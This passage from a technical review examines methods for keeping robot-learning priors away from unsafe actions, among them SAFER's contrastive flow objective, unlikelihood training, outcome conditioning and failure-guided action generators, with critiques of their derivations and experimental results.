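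One test was FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid with holes, where reaching the goal earns 1 and falling into a hole carries no penalty. The new method learned from the same safe behaviour as standard Q-learning, but it learned faster and varied less between runs. It also gave lower values to states near the holes, whose values standard Q-learning overestimated.

The other test was CartPole, in which an agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Lim and colleagues counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. With only two actions, left and right, the method consistently reached the best possible performance, while most competing algorithms failed or were unstable. It also learned stably with continuous actions and a behaviour policy that imitated a controller. At most levels of return, its largest pole angles were smaller than those of the other methods.

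The weak results came with continuous actions and a behaviour policy learned from a safe dataset, the setting closest to a behaviour prior in robotics. The learned policies were overly cautious and earned low returns, which Lim and colleagues attribute to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy. They acknowledge that likelihood training may also leave some probability on actions outside the safe data, which the exponential can then multiply.

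For discrete actions, their method adds a little probability to every action to keep the KL divergence finite. This does no obvious damage in FrozenLake. The log contains no moves into holes, so their values stay at the initial zero, while good moves have positive values and therefore get more weight from the exponential. The same default could be dangerous in Slack and colleagues' tasks, where every step before success gives a reward of −1. A clean lift has a value of −4 there, so an untried press with a default value of 0 would seem better by 4. At $\lambda = 0.1$, that difference multiplies the odds of the press relative to the lift by $e^{40}$.

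### Leaving the prior after exploration

Keeping the learner close to the prior also limits what it can achieve. *SPAARS* (Swaminathan and Hazra, 2026) therefore constrains the learner at first and removes the constraint later. In the basic version, the agent explores by choosing latent codes, which a conditional VAE trained on demonstrations decodes into motor commands. Meanwhile, a second policy learns to copy those commands. The second policy then takes control and can output any action.

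They prove that the best return available through the codes falls short of the best possible return by at most

$$\frac{L\, \varepsilon_{\text{rec}}}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{rec}}$ is the typical error when the VAE reconstructs a recorded action, and $L$ limits how quickly the value changes with the action. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the denominator multiplies the error by 100, although they expect the real gap to be much smaller. The proof also assumes that the data cover what the best policy would do, so it doesn't apply if the best lift is a slant that nobody demonstrated.

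Exploration through the codes can be unsafe even if the demonstrations are safe, though Swaminathan and Hazra describe it as "safe by construction" in that case. A decoder trained on safe actions can still produce unsafe ones that lie between them, and Pertsch and colleagues' agent often hit walls when it picked at random among skills learned from successful trajectories.

After the handover, even this protection no longer applies. An alternative version switches to the second policy only where a group of value networks consistently predicts that it would earn clearly more reward. Requiring consistent predictions guards against unfamiliar actions whose value is uncertain. But the test compares reward, so if scraping the wall reliably earned enough extra, the method would switch to the second policy there. An older method, PLAS, allows only a small correction to each decoded action. If the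 decoder's actions never drift more than 1.5 cm, a correction of up to 0.5 cm can reach the safe slant at 2 cm but not the wall at 3 cm.

SPAARS improved performance. In the simulated kitchen, the version with the switch used OPAL's skills and reached 82.5% of the maximum return, compared with 75% for SUPE, a method that keeps exploring through skills. On two simulated walking tasks, the basic version scored 92.7 and 102.9, against 66.3 and 78.3 for an offline algorithm, although that algorithm had no further practice in the simulator. Swaminathan and Hazra measured returns, not violations, so the experiments do not test the safety claim. On one of the walking tasks, returns dipped as control passed to the second policy, which is harmless in simulation but might make a physical robot fall.

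## Training the prior to make known unsafe actions unlikely

Filtering unsafe actions out of the log does not train a prior against them. Slack and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe actions in the data and train their prior, SAFER, to give those actions low density. SAFER uses the same kind of flow as PARROT, but adds a training term for unsafe actions and an input that summarises recent images. It also limits which codes the downstream learner can choose.

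### A safety variable inferred from recent images

One camera image may not show everything that matters for safety. For example, the gripper may hide an object that was visible a few steps earlier. SAFER's flow therefore has an extra input, the *safety variable* $c$, which gives the action $a = f_\phi(z; s, c)$. In the final model, $c$ is a vector of eight numbers. A neural network takes $\Lambda$, a sliding window of 16 states, and outputs a Gaussian $q_\rho(c \mid \Lambda)$ over the possible values of $c$.

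With safe data alone, training would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q_\rho(c \mid \Lambda)}\big[\ln p_\phi(a \mid s, c)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\rho(c \mid \Lambda) \,\|\, p(c)\big).$$

A VAE maximises this lower bound on the log-likelihood. The first term favours a high density on the recorded action, and the second keeps the distribution of $c$ close to a fixed distribution $p(c)$. Since $c$ is unlabelled and neither term makes it represent anything about safety, any such meaning has to come from the unsafe data.

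### From a chance constraint to a contrast

Slack and colleagues bring in the unsafe data through a *chance constraint*, a requirement that may fail with only a limited probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_{c \sim q_\rho}\big(p_\phi(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c) > \epsilon\big) \leq \xi.$$

The density of a recorded unsafe action may exceed $\epsilon$ for at most a share $\xi$ of the plausible values of $c$. Training subtracts $\lambda' \xi$ from the objective to keep $\xi$ small.

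This constraint is weaker than a limit on how often the robot acts unsafely. Its probability is over values of $c$, not over actions, and $\epsilon$ limits the density at one recorded action instead of the total probability of the unsafe region.

The constraint is hard to optimise directly, so Slack and colleagues apply Markov's inequality. If a non-negative quantity has average $m$, it exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at most $m/\epsilon$. They can therefore replace the penalty with $\frac{\lambda'}{\epsilon} p_\phi(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)$, averaged over $c$, and the result is a true lower bound on the original objective. They then write $\lambda$ for $\lambda'/\epsilon$ and replace $p$ with $\ln p$, "for better numerical stability". This gives SAFER's contrastive objective:

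$$\max_{\rho, \phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q_\rho}\big[\ln p_\phi(a \mid s, c) - \lambda \ln p_\phi(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\rho(c \mid \Lambda) \,\|\, p(c)\big).$$

The paper still calls this a lower bound, but after the last replacement it no longer is one. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\lambda' = 1$ and an unsafe action has density 0.5 for every $c$, the original penalty is 1 and the Markov penalty is 5, which is larger, as the bound requires. The logarithmic penalty is 10 × ln 0.5, or −6.9, so violating the constraint raises the objective. Adding a constant would not restore the bound, because the logarithmic penalty falls without limit as the density approaches zero. The objective may still train a good prior, but the derivation no longer connects it to the chance constraint, and $\epsilon$ no longer appears in the objective.

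In the formula, the safe and unsafe actions also share a state, but the training algorithm samples them in separate batches, each with its own states. With camera images, most states have only one recorded action. If that action is unsafe, the objective lowers its density without favouring any particular replacement. The density in each state must integrate to one, so the probability moves to other actions in that state. Safe records from similar states influence where it goes only to the extent that the network generalises.

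### What the contrast can add

Schmier, Koethe and Straehle (2022), in *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection*, analyse the same objective for images. They train a flow to raise the likelihood of familiar data and lower that of a contrasting dataset. They show that, with unlimited data and equal weights on the two terms, the flow learns the difference between the two densities wherever the familiar data's density is higher, rescaled to integrate to one. The trained flow matched this prediction in a one-dimensional test with two overlapping Gaussians.

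With SAFER's weight, the corresponding density in each state is proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\; p_{\text{safe}}(a \mid s) - \lambda\, p_{\text{unsafe}}(a \mid s)\big).$$

If the state determines which actions are unsafe, no action appears in both datasets for the same state. The subtraction then leaves the safe density unchanged, and plain maximum likelihood on safe data would approach the same result. The contrast can therefore help only when the data or the model is limited, as is always the case in robotics. In the box, one press labelled unsafe would be enough to tell it apart from the safe slant.

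The contrast cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones if the state leaves out the hazard. In the earlier example, the obstacle is to the left or right of the box, outside the camera's view. If the log contains both safe moves and collisions, then given the image alone, half of the safe moves go left and half go right, and the same is true of the unsafe moves. Subtracting one distribution from the other therefore favours neither direction. An earlier image that shows the obstacle would separate the two cases, and the safety variable can supply this kind of information.

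### Penalties that grow and penalties that fade

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) proposed a similar remedy for repetition in language models. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They blame the likelihood objective itself for leaving too much probability on repeats. Their *unlikelihood training* keeps the usual log-likelihood and adds a loss of $-\alpha \ln(1 - p)$ for each token the model should avoid, such as one already used in the passage. This made the text less repetitive without making the model worse at predicting human text. Welleck and colleagues credit He and Glass with a related method, negative training, which discouraged malicious replies in dialogue models.

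The unlikelihood loss approaches zero as the unwanted token's probability does, so it has little further effect on a token that training has already suppressed. SAFER's penalty, by contrast, keeps pushing down the density of unsafe actions that are already unlikely. SAFER cannot simply adopt the unlikelihood loss because its flow outputs densities, which can exceed 1, and $\ln(1 - p)$ is then undefined.

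Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, analyse the form that SAFER uses, a log-likelihood with a negative weight, in language models. They prove that the loss has no lower limit, and that its derivative with respect to the probability grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. They therefore keep $\ln p$ for good answers and use plain $p$ for bad ones. SAFER's derivation also had plain $p$ until its last step replaced it with $\ln p$, so the two papers make opposite replacements, both for stability. SAFER's choice helps because a computer handles the logarithm of a tiny density better than the density itself, while RIFT's helps because an optimiser can lower the logarithm without limit.

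Learning from incorrect answers also improved results. Liu and colleagues trained one small model on its own correct and incorrect answers, and it averaged 37.0% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 25.6% when it trained only on the correct ones. For another model, the scores were 44.3% and 42.4%. These benchmarks measure accuracy, not how often a model repeats a particular known mistake.

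Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negative Self-Distillation* that the unlikelihood loss becomes infinite as $p$ approaches 1, so it penalises most heavily the tokens the model is sure of, including punctuation. They replace it with $1/(2-p)$, which never exceeds 1. They also penalise a token only if its probability rises when they prompt the same model to reason badly, for instance as a "careless reasoner". This spares ordinary words that occur in both good and bad reasoning. The method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by between 2.3 and 7.5 percentage points, depending on model size. The label on each step in SAFER similarly keeps the harmless movements of an unsafe rollout out of the penalty.

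For a softmax policy, we can calculate how strongly each penalty pushes down the score of an unsafe action with probability $p$. All four penalties have a weight of 1, and the last row leaves out token selection.

| Penalty | Proposed by | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln p$ | Slack and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| $p$ | Liu and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
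| $-\ln(1-p)$ | Welleck and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| $1/(2-p)$ | Pei and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

None of these pushes exceeds 1, so for a softmax the problem with $\ln p$ is more that the push never fades than that it grows without limit. The problem is worse for a Gaussian with a fixed width, because the push on the centre is proportional to its distance from the unsafe action and so gets stronger as the centre moves away.

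### Side effects on other actions

Lowering the probability of one action moves probability to others, but not always to the right ones. Suppose a softmax policy gives the straight lift 0.90, the safe slant 0.09 and the press 0.01. One gradient step of size 1 against $\ln p$ of the press changes these to about 0.956, 0.042 and 0.002. The press becomes rarer, but the slant also loses more than half its probability, although the data give no reason to make it less likely. The unlikelihood loss would leave all three almost unchanged, because the press was already rare.

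*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect" and studies it in the fine-tuning of language models. The less likely the penalised output already is, the more probability the other outputs lose to the most likely one. This would be harmless in the box example, where the most likely lift is safe, but it could be dangerous in a state where the prior's most likely action is an unsafe one that nobody labelled. SAFER's prior is a flow, not a softmax, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

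Unlikelihood training can also fail when a state has several unwanted actions. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that it does not reliably penalise each of them and can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens. For example, suppose a policy presses against the right wall with probability 0.6 and the left wall with probability 0.1, and both actions are labelled unsafe. A gradient step of size 1 on the unlikelihood loss lowers the first probability to 0.37 but raises the second to 0.11.

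### Keeping SAFER's training stable

Slack and colleagues deal with the unbounded term by clipping large gradients and freezing the term if it starts to diverge. They tried values of 0.0001 and 0.00001 for $\lambda$ and report relatively little difference. The choice of optimiser and the KL term on the safety variable mattered more. Training with Adam, a common default, sometimes diverged. When they dropped the KL term and treated $c$ as an ordinary vector, training diverged quickly across a range of settings.

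With $\lambda = 0.0001$, lowering an unsafe action's log-density by 10,000 nats improves the objective as much as raising a safe action's by one. The contrast therefore has little influence unless the model can make very large reductions while barely lowering the likelihood of the safe data. A flexible flow can sometimes do this, which is also why the term needs freezing. The final likelihood of the unsafe actions then depends on when the term froze, not on a level a developer chose.

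A fixed floor on the log-likelihood is more predictable. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on images with almost the same objective, but stopped lowering an unwanted image's likelihood once its log-likelihood fell below −100,000 (−30,000 for simpler greyscale images). Schmier and colleagues similarly clamp the log-likelihood of their contrasting data. In SAFER, a floor at $\ln \epsilon$ would stop lowering an unsafe action's likelihood at the density the chance constraint allows.

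### The limit on codes

Even a very unlikely action has a code in an invertible flow, so Slack and colleagues also restrict the learner to codes whose components all lie between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. They argue that some $\eta$ makes all the allowed actions safe. Their proposition assumes that every state has a safe action and that training has given every safe action a much higher density than every unsafe one. They reason that the unsafe actions must have codes further from zero, because codes near zero have the highest density under the Gaussian.

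The second assumption already includes most of the conclusion. SAFER's objective has no term for a safe slant that nobody recorded, so optimising it does not ensure that the slant has a higher density than the press. The assumption also fails at the wall if the density is continuous, because a lift that just touches the wall is then nearly as likely as one that just misses it.

Even if the assumption held, the conclusion would not follow, because the proof leaves out the flow's determinant. An action's density is the Gaussian density of its code multiplied by this determinant, which corrects for stretching. The racing driver who passes an obstacle on either side is a counterexample if the flow stretches codes near zero by 100 metres per unit, to jump across the obstacle, and codes on the safe routes by 0.5 metres per unit.

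| | Code | Gaussian density of the code | Density of the position, per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the obstacle | 0 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Safe route | 1 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Outer edge of the safe route | 2 | 0.054 | 0.11 |

The density at every safe position is at least 27 times the density at the crash, roughly as the proposition assumes. But the crash has the code 0, so every range around zero includes it, however small $\eta$ is.

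Slack and colleagues choose $\eta$ from labelled data. They start with a wide range and run the flow backwards to find the code of each logged action. From the pairs whose codes fall inside the range, they draw a sample with the desired proportions, such as 85% safe and 15% unsafe. They set $\eta$ to the largest code component in that sample and repeat until it converges. The sample has the desired proportions by construction, but the new range can still contain unsafe pairs left out of the sample, so the procedure as described does not ensure that at most 15% of the logged actions inside the range are unsafe.

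The SAFER paper reports that the limits were well calibrated when tested at 0%, 15%, 30% and 45% by drawing random actions from SAFER on each evaluation task and counting the unsafe ones. This is more reassuring than the proposition, but a trained learner does not draw codes at random and could settle on the unsafe part of the allowed range.

### Six grasping tasks

Slack and colleagues built their log by running a scripted policy from Singh and colleagues on all 40 of their simulated box tasks. They evaluated SAFER on six of the more complex tasks, so the prior had already trained on data from those six. The experiment therefore tests whether SAFER makes learning faster and safer on familiar tasks, but not whether its safety carries over to new ones.

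On each task, a downstream learner trained for 50,000 steps with SAC, using a limit on codes meant to allow at most 15% unsafe actions. Slack and colleagues compared it with four alternatives:

- SAC from scratch, with no prior.
- PARROT, trained only on safe steps from successful rollouts.
- Contextual PARROT, which adds the safety variable but trains on the same safe data, without the contrast.
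- Prior Explore, which takes 90% of its actions from SAFER's own map and the rest from a SAC agent.

The first table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Task | SAFER | PARROT | Contextual PARROT | Prior Explore | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 87.4 | 12.8 | 24.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 89.3 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 28.1 | 16.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
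| 5 | 54.4 | 33.9 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 83.3 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The second gives the number of violations in 50,000 steps, with standard deviations.

| Task | SAFER | PARROT | Contextual PARROT | Prior Explore | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 ± 184 | 6,332 ± 3,026 | 5,929 ± 2,964 | 6,203 ± 551 | 2,045 ± 236 |
| 2 | 51 ± 61 | 307 ± 291 | 1,576 ± 1,208 | 2,240 ± 634 | 876 ± 117 |
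| 3 | 10 ± 14 | 13 ± 21 | 1,039 ± 777 | 2,867 ± 853 | 1,055 ± 216 |
| 4 | 455 ± 470 | 541 ± 461 | 5,056 ± 1,778 | 4,525 ± 826 | 2,736 ± 147 |
| 5 | 1,707 ± 292 | 2,414 ± 314 | 2,796 ± 624 | 4,669 ± 542 | 2,188 ± 405 |
| 6 | 7 ± 9 | 932 ± 844 | 2,085 ± 1,951 | 2,596 ± 703 | 756 ± 293 |

SAFER has the best average in every row of both tables, though many would expect it to trade success for safety. Slack and colleagues suggest that discouraging unsafe behaviour also narrows the search to more useful behaviour.

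SAFER's safety advantage over PARROT is less consistent than the averages suggest. On tasks 3 and 4, the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, and on task 2 the ranges within one standard deviation overlap. SAFER's average violation counts for the six tasks sum to 2,840 and PARROT's to 10,539, but task 1 accounts for about three quarters of that gap. The gains in success rate are harder to judge because the listed standard deviations, which run from 0.0 to 0.3, look like fractions, not percentage points. If they are, the ranges for the two methods' success rates on task 4 also overlap.

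SAFER was safer than the alternatives but still committed violations. On task 5, the arm touched the box on 3.4% of steps. The 15% limit was also fairly loose, since the highest average in the table, PARROT's on task 1, is 12.7% of steps. Slack and colleagues chose 15% because it balanced success and safety well, but the comparison of limits they show comes from only one of the six evaluation tasks, task 5. A much tighter limit on that task reduced violations but kept the learner from exploring enough to succeed.

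### Which part of SAFER did the work

Contextual PARROT is the method closest to SAFER without the contrast, and it had more violations than SAFER on all six tasks. It also had more than plain PARROT on five of them, so the safety variable alone did not make the prior safer.

The contrast was not enough without the safety variable either. When Slack and colleagues trained SAFER without the variable on tasks 2 and 5, success never exceeded 10% and violations were quite high. They report success of at least 60% for the full method on both tasks, although their table gives 54.4% for task 5. Training without the variable may have failed because a single image left out information that separates safe actions from unsafe ones, but the experiment does not test this.

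The paper describes the limit on codes as part of SAFER and does not mention one in its descriptions of PARROT, contextual PARROT and Prior Explore. If those methods ran without a limit, SAFER's advantage over contextual PARROT combines the effects of the contrast and the limit. Running contextual PARROT with a limit chosen in the same way would separate the two effects.

Prior Explore's results show that this matters in practice. It used the map that Slack and colleagues trained for SAFER, including the contrastive training, yet it had more violations than SAC from scratch on all six tasks. Prior Explore's SAC agent chose the action in only about 5,000 of the 50,000 steps, and the prior chose the rest. Even if every step the agent chose on task 1 was a violation, at least roughly 1,200 more must have happened while the prior was choosing.

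This result is evidence that the contrast alone does not make the prior safe to sample from. Some of SAFER's safety probably came from the limit on codes, or from how the downstream learner used them. However, the result does not prove that SAFER's prior rated the unsafe actions as likely. The SAC agent may have pushed the arm against the box, leaving the prior to act from an unfamiliar position with the arm still in contact. Prior Explore also rarely completed a task, so its arm may have spent more time near the walls.

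### Hazards unlike the labelled ones

The contrast applies only to the kinds of unsafe action in the log, and experiments with image models show how narrow its effect can be. In the experiment with a floor on the log-likelihood, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs and lower that of celebrity photographs. The flow separated the two clearly but still gave images of house numbers about the same likelihood as the CIFAR-10 photographs. When they used house numbers as the unwanted data, the celebrity photographs kept a high likelihood. They note, however, that in an earlier experiment by other researchers, with a different kind of model and a much more varied collection of unwanted images, CIFAR-10 consistently scored higher than all the other benchmark datasets.

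Schmier and colleagues also found that varied contrasting images work better than narrow ones. They trained a flow on features of deer photographs and tested how well it could recognise other subjects as unfamiliar. When trained with a broad collection of contrasting images, the flow ranked a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random deer 96.7% of the time. With only horses as the contrast, the figure was 93%, slightly worse than with no contrast. Adding some horses to the broad collection helped the flow recognise horses as unfamiliar.

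However, performance stayed almost constant even when 90% of the contrasting images showed the familiar subject, because the shared part cancels out when one density is subtracted from the other. This suggests that labels for whole rollouts might be enough to train a robot prior, even though the rollouts labelled unsafe would include many harmless steps. Nobody has shown this for SAFER, and the harmless steps would cancel out only if they were distributed like those in the safe data.

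In the box, a narrow set of unsafe examples could make the prior less safe. Suppose the safe lifts all go straight up and the labelled violations all press against the right-hand wall, 3 cm away. With a Gaussian prior of fixed width 1 cm, the contrastive objective moves the centre to $-3\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ cm, away from the right-hand wall and towards the left-hand one.

| $\lambda$ | Centre of the prior | Touches the right wall | Touches the left wall |
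|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cm | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 cm to the left | 0.04% | 0.38% |
| 0.3 | 1.29 cm to the left | 0.001% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 3 cm to the left | almost never | 50% |

A flow could lower the density near the right wall without shifting the rest of the distribution, and SAFER's $\lambda$ was far smaller than any of these values. The example still shows that a falling density on the labelled violations is no evidence that the total chance of a violation is falling.

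The grasping experiment does not test this weakness. A single scripted policy produced all the unsafe examples, and every violation in training and evaluation was contact with a box. Training a kitchen robot would also require examples of spills, dropped knives and pinched fingers. Slack and colleagues recommend collecting such data from existing records or a simulator rather than by running an unsafe policy in the real world. A simulator can supply many violations, but only of the kinds its developers thought to include.

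## Modelling safe and unsafe actions under separate labels

SAFER learns from unsafe actions by lowering their log-likelihood, which makes its training hard to keep stable. *Outcome conditioning* keeps ordinary likelihood training and gives the model the outcome as an extra input. If $y_i$ marks record $i$ as good or bad, training maximises

$$\sum_i \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i, y_i).$$

The model then learns two distributions, $\pi(a \mid s, \text{good})$ and $\pi(a \mid s, \text{bad})$. Training still raises the probability of a recorded press against the wall, but mainly under the bad label. The robot chooses its actions by sampling from the good distribution, and it can also use the bad one to steer away from bad actions.

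The earlier log contains 80 straight lifts and 20 presses against the wall. If someone labels the presses as bad, an imperfect model might leave 1% of the probability under each label for every lift it has not seen with that label.

| | Straight lift | Safe slant | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no label | 78.6% | 1.0% | 20.4% |
| Good label | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Good label, steering away from bad | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

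The values in the last row are the probabilities under the good label, each divided by the square root of the probability under the bad label, then rescaled to add up to one.

Sampling under the good label is no better here than filtering. A model with separate parameters for each label would learn the same distribution as a filtered model, from the 80 straight lifts alone, and would give the slant and the press equal probability. Steering makes the press less likely than the slant, because the press is common among the bad records and the slant is not. In a real model, the two labels share most of a network, so bad records can also improve sampling under the good label, for instance by helping the model recognise objects.

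Steering can help even with unlimited data if an action is only sometimes harmful. Suppose the operator hurries half of all lifts, and that hurried lifts slip one time in ten while careful lifts never slip. Hurried lifts then make up 47% of the lifts that end well, so filtering barely reduces their share. But all the bad lifts are hurried. If the model gives hurried lifts a probability of 95% under the bad label, the same square-root steering cuts their share from 47% to 17%.

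### Labels from estimated progress

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses outcome conditioning to improve a VLA through practice. The robot attempts a task many times, sometimes with a person taking over to correct it, and people label each episode as a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The method uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, or how much better things went than expected. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the model's input includes the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive. When the robot works on its own, the model's input includes the positive label.

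This differs from the advantage-weighted prior in *Keep Doing What Worked*, which gives the worse actions a weight of zero. Amin and colleagues object that weighting methods discard or heavily discount much of the data. When they used one such method to train a policy on the same laundry data, it reached a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly. On their hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice with advantage labels more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

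They also tested whether the method could stop their policy from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, a mistake it often made. After two rounds of practice with 600 attempts each, and no further demonstrations or corrections, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Likelihood training can therefore make a known mistake rare when the data include labelled examples of it.

Training sometimes omits the label, so the model also learns a distribution without one. A developer can then exaggerate the difference between the two:

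$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s) \left( \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{positive})}{\pi(a \mid s)} \right)^{\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives ordinary sampling under the positive label, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to actions that the label makes more likely. Amin and colleagues warn that strong guidance can push actions to the extremes of what the policy can do and make the robot move aggressively. They normally keep $\beta$ at 1 and adjust the threshold instead.

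The labels reflect success and speed, not safety. Each step before success reduces the reward, as in the box tasks, so a quick action that scrapes something could still be labelled positive. A stricter definition of success can cover some hazards. In the espresso task, for example, an episode fails if the robot drops the coffee holder or spills the coffee.

### Steering away from failures

*Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) presents Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning (AFIL), which uses two action generators to produce the good and bad distributions. The generators share the part of a vision-language-action (VLA) model that processes images and instructions, but one trains on successful trajectories and the other on failed ones. The second generator adds about 13% to the model's size.

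Both generators follow π0.5 in predicting a velocity at each step from noise to action, and AFIL combines the two predictions:

$$v = v_{\text{succ}} - \lambda\, v_{\text{fail}}, \qquad \lambda = \alpha\big(1 - \cos(v_{\text{succ}}, v_{\text{fail}})\big).$$

With a fixed $\lambda$, this approximates sampling in proportion to $p_{\text{succ}} / p_{\text{fail}}^{\lambda}$. The table of lifts uses this steering with $\lambda = 0.5$.

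The cosine makes the weight $\lambda$ depend on the angle between the two generators' velocities. $\lambda$ is 0 when the velocities point the same way, $\alpha$ when they are at right angles, and $2\alpha$ when they point in opposite directions. At the start of an episode, successful and failed attempts both reach for the object, so strong steering would suppress a movement the robot needs. Once a grasp starts to slip, the velocities diverge and the steering gets stronger.

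As written, the formula can also produce very large steps. With $\alpha = 1$ and two velocities of equal length in opposite directions, it gives three times the success generator's velocity. Zheng and colleagues justify the cosine with a derivation, but the derivation assumes that moving away from the failure generator's prediction can correct the success generator's errors. In their tests, $\alpha = 1$ worked best. At $\alpha = 5$, the success rate for stacking cubes fell to 76.0%, just below the 76.7% without guidance.

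Steering away from one hazard can also bring the robot closer to another, as contrastive training can. Suppose the success and failure distributions in the box are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the first centred on the straight lift and the second on the right-hand wall, 3 cm away. With a fixed weight of 0.05, which worked best in Zheng and colleagues' tests, exact steering would lower the chance of touching the right wall from 0.13% to 0.10% but raise the chance of touching the left wall from 0.13% to 0.28%.

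### The gain from corrections and the gain from guidance

Zheng and colleagues collected failures by running an existing policy, so nobody had to design the mistakes. A motion planner then computed recoveries from some of them. The success generator trains on these corrections as good examples, while the raw failures go only to the failure generator.

The simulated experiments added one ingredient at a time. Each figure is a success rate over 150 attempts.

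| Task | Successes only | + corrections | + fixed guidance | + adaptive guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a cube | 71.3% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| Stand a peg upright | 70.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 90.7% |
| Pull a cube to a target | 60.0% | 92.0% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| Bowl on plate, spoon on bowl | 38.6% | 45.3% | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| Can and banana on plate | 39.3% | 56.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |

On average, corrections added 14 percentage points. Fixed guidance added another 4, and making it adaptive added 6 more. The corrections also enlarged the training set, from 1,500 good trajectories to 2,500. When Zheng and colleagues kept the total at 1,500 and made half of them corrections, success at pulling the cube still rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The gains on the other two tasks were only 2.7 and 6.7 points, so part of the benefit in the table probably comes from having more data.

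Guidance can improve success without corrections. On the bowl-and-spoon task, guidance alone raised success from 38.6% to 50.7%, corrections alone raised it to 45.3%, and the two together raised it to 56.7%.

In a paired comparison on the can-and-banana task, 43 attempts succeeded only with guidance and 20 succeeded only without it, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of those 20 may be due to randomness in sampling, but others could be cases where guidance spoiled a good action.

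Corrections mattered more when the objects or scenes were unfamiliar.

| Task | Successes only | + corrections | + adaptive guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand an unfamiliar cylinder upright | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stack cubes in a cluttered scene | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Sort unfamiliar fruit | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

Here corrections added an average of 36 points and guidance about 8. This fits the earlier evidence on coverage.

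A real robot arm succeeded in picking up a yellow cube in 50% of attempts without guidance and 92% with it, over 50 attempts in each condition. Both conditions used the same trained model, so the whole gain is due to guidance. Two of the five starting positions account for 16 of the 21 additional successes.

All these figures measure task success. When Zheng and colleagues classified a sample of the simulated failures, 63% were failed grasps and 23% were episodes in which the robot attempted nothing. They had no category for collisions. The failure generator therefore learned mostly from harmless failures, and a successful lift that scraped the wall would have been training data for the success generator. They say that AFIL does not guarantee safe behaviour. The same two generators could be trained on labels for safety violations instead, but these experiments do not show how well that would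 work.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a single generator, with "success:" or "failure:" in front of each instruction. With guidance, it averaged 66% on the five main tasks, compared with 80% for two generators and 70% for training on successes and corrections without any raw failures. They suggest that the failed actions altered the generator's behaviour under the success label too.

Ai and colleagues had better results with labels in the prompt. They trained eight versions of π0.7 on laundry folding, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the demonstrations, with and without labels for quality, speed and mistakes. Performance kept improving with labels as they added worse data, but could decline without them. Their labels are more detailed than a single word for the outcome, which may be one reason for the better results.

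### When the safe and unsafe ways both succeed

A robot that passes someone a knife blade-first has completed the handover, so a success label cannot distinguish it from one that offers the handle. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead labels how the robot performs the task. It starts with a policy that has already learned several ways to do the task and edits it to use only the acceptable ones.

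The method first trains a small classifier to recognise each way of doing the task from the policy's internal features or predicted actions. It then freezes the classifier and adjusts the policy so that, on unwanted examples, the classifier predicts an acceptable way. Ordinary cloning on the acceptable examples preserves the robot's skill. The adjustment skips any moment at which the classifier already gives the unwanted way a probability of at least 50%, because a robot that has started on a route cannot easily switch. The adjustment takes fewer than 500 training steps, and the finished policy runs without the classifier.

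One experiment shows why more good data may not be enough. A walking robot that had learned to go both left and right chose the desired side 50% of the time. Brief further cloning on demonstrations of the desired side left that figure at 49%. The adjustment alone reduced it to 27%, because the robot often failed to finish. Using both raised it to 84%.

Retraining from scratch on filtered demonstrations worked slightly better than editing the policy. Across four simulated tasks, the original policies finished in the desired way 40% of the time on average, the edited ones 84% and the retrained ones 88%. The gap was wider for the larger π0.5, where editing reached 59% and retraining 80.5% on a task with four possible routes. Filtering is therefore the better choice for developers who still have the demonstrations and can retrain. Editing also works on labelled rollouts from the policy itself,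 so it is an option when the original data are unavailable.

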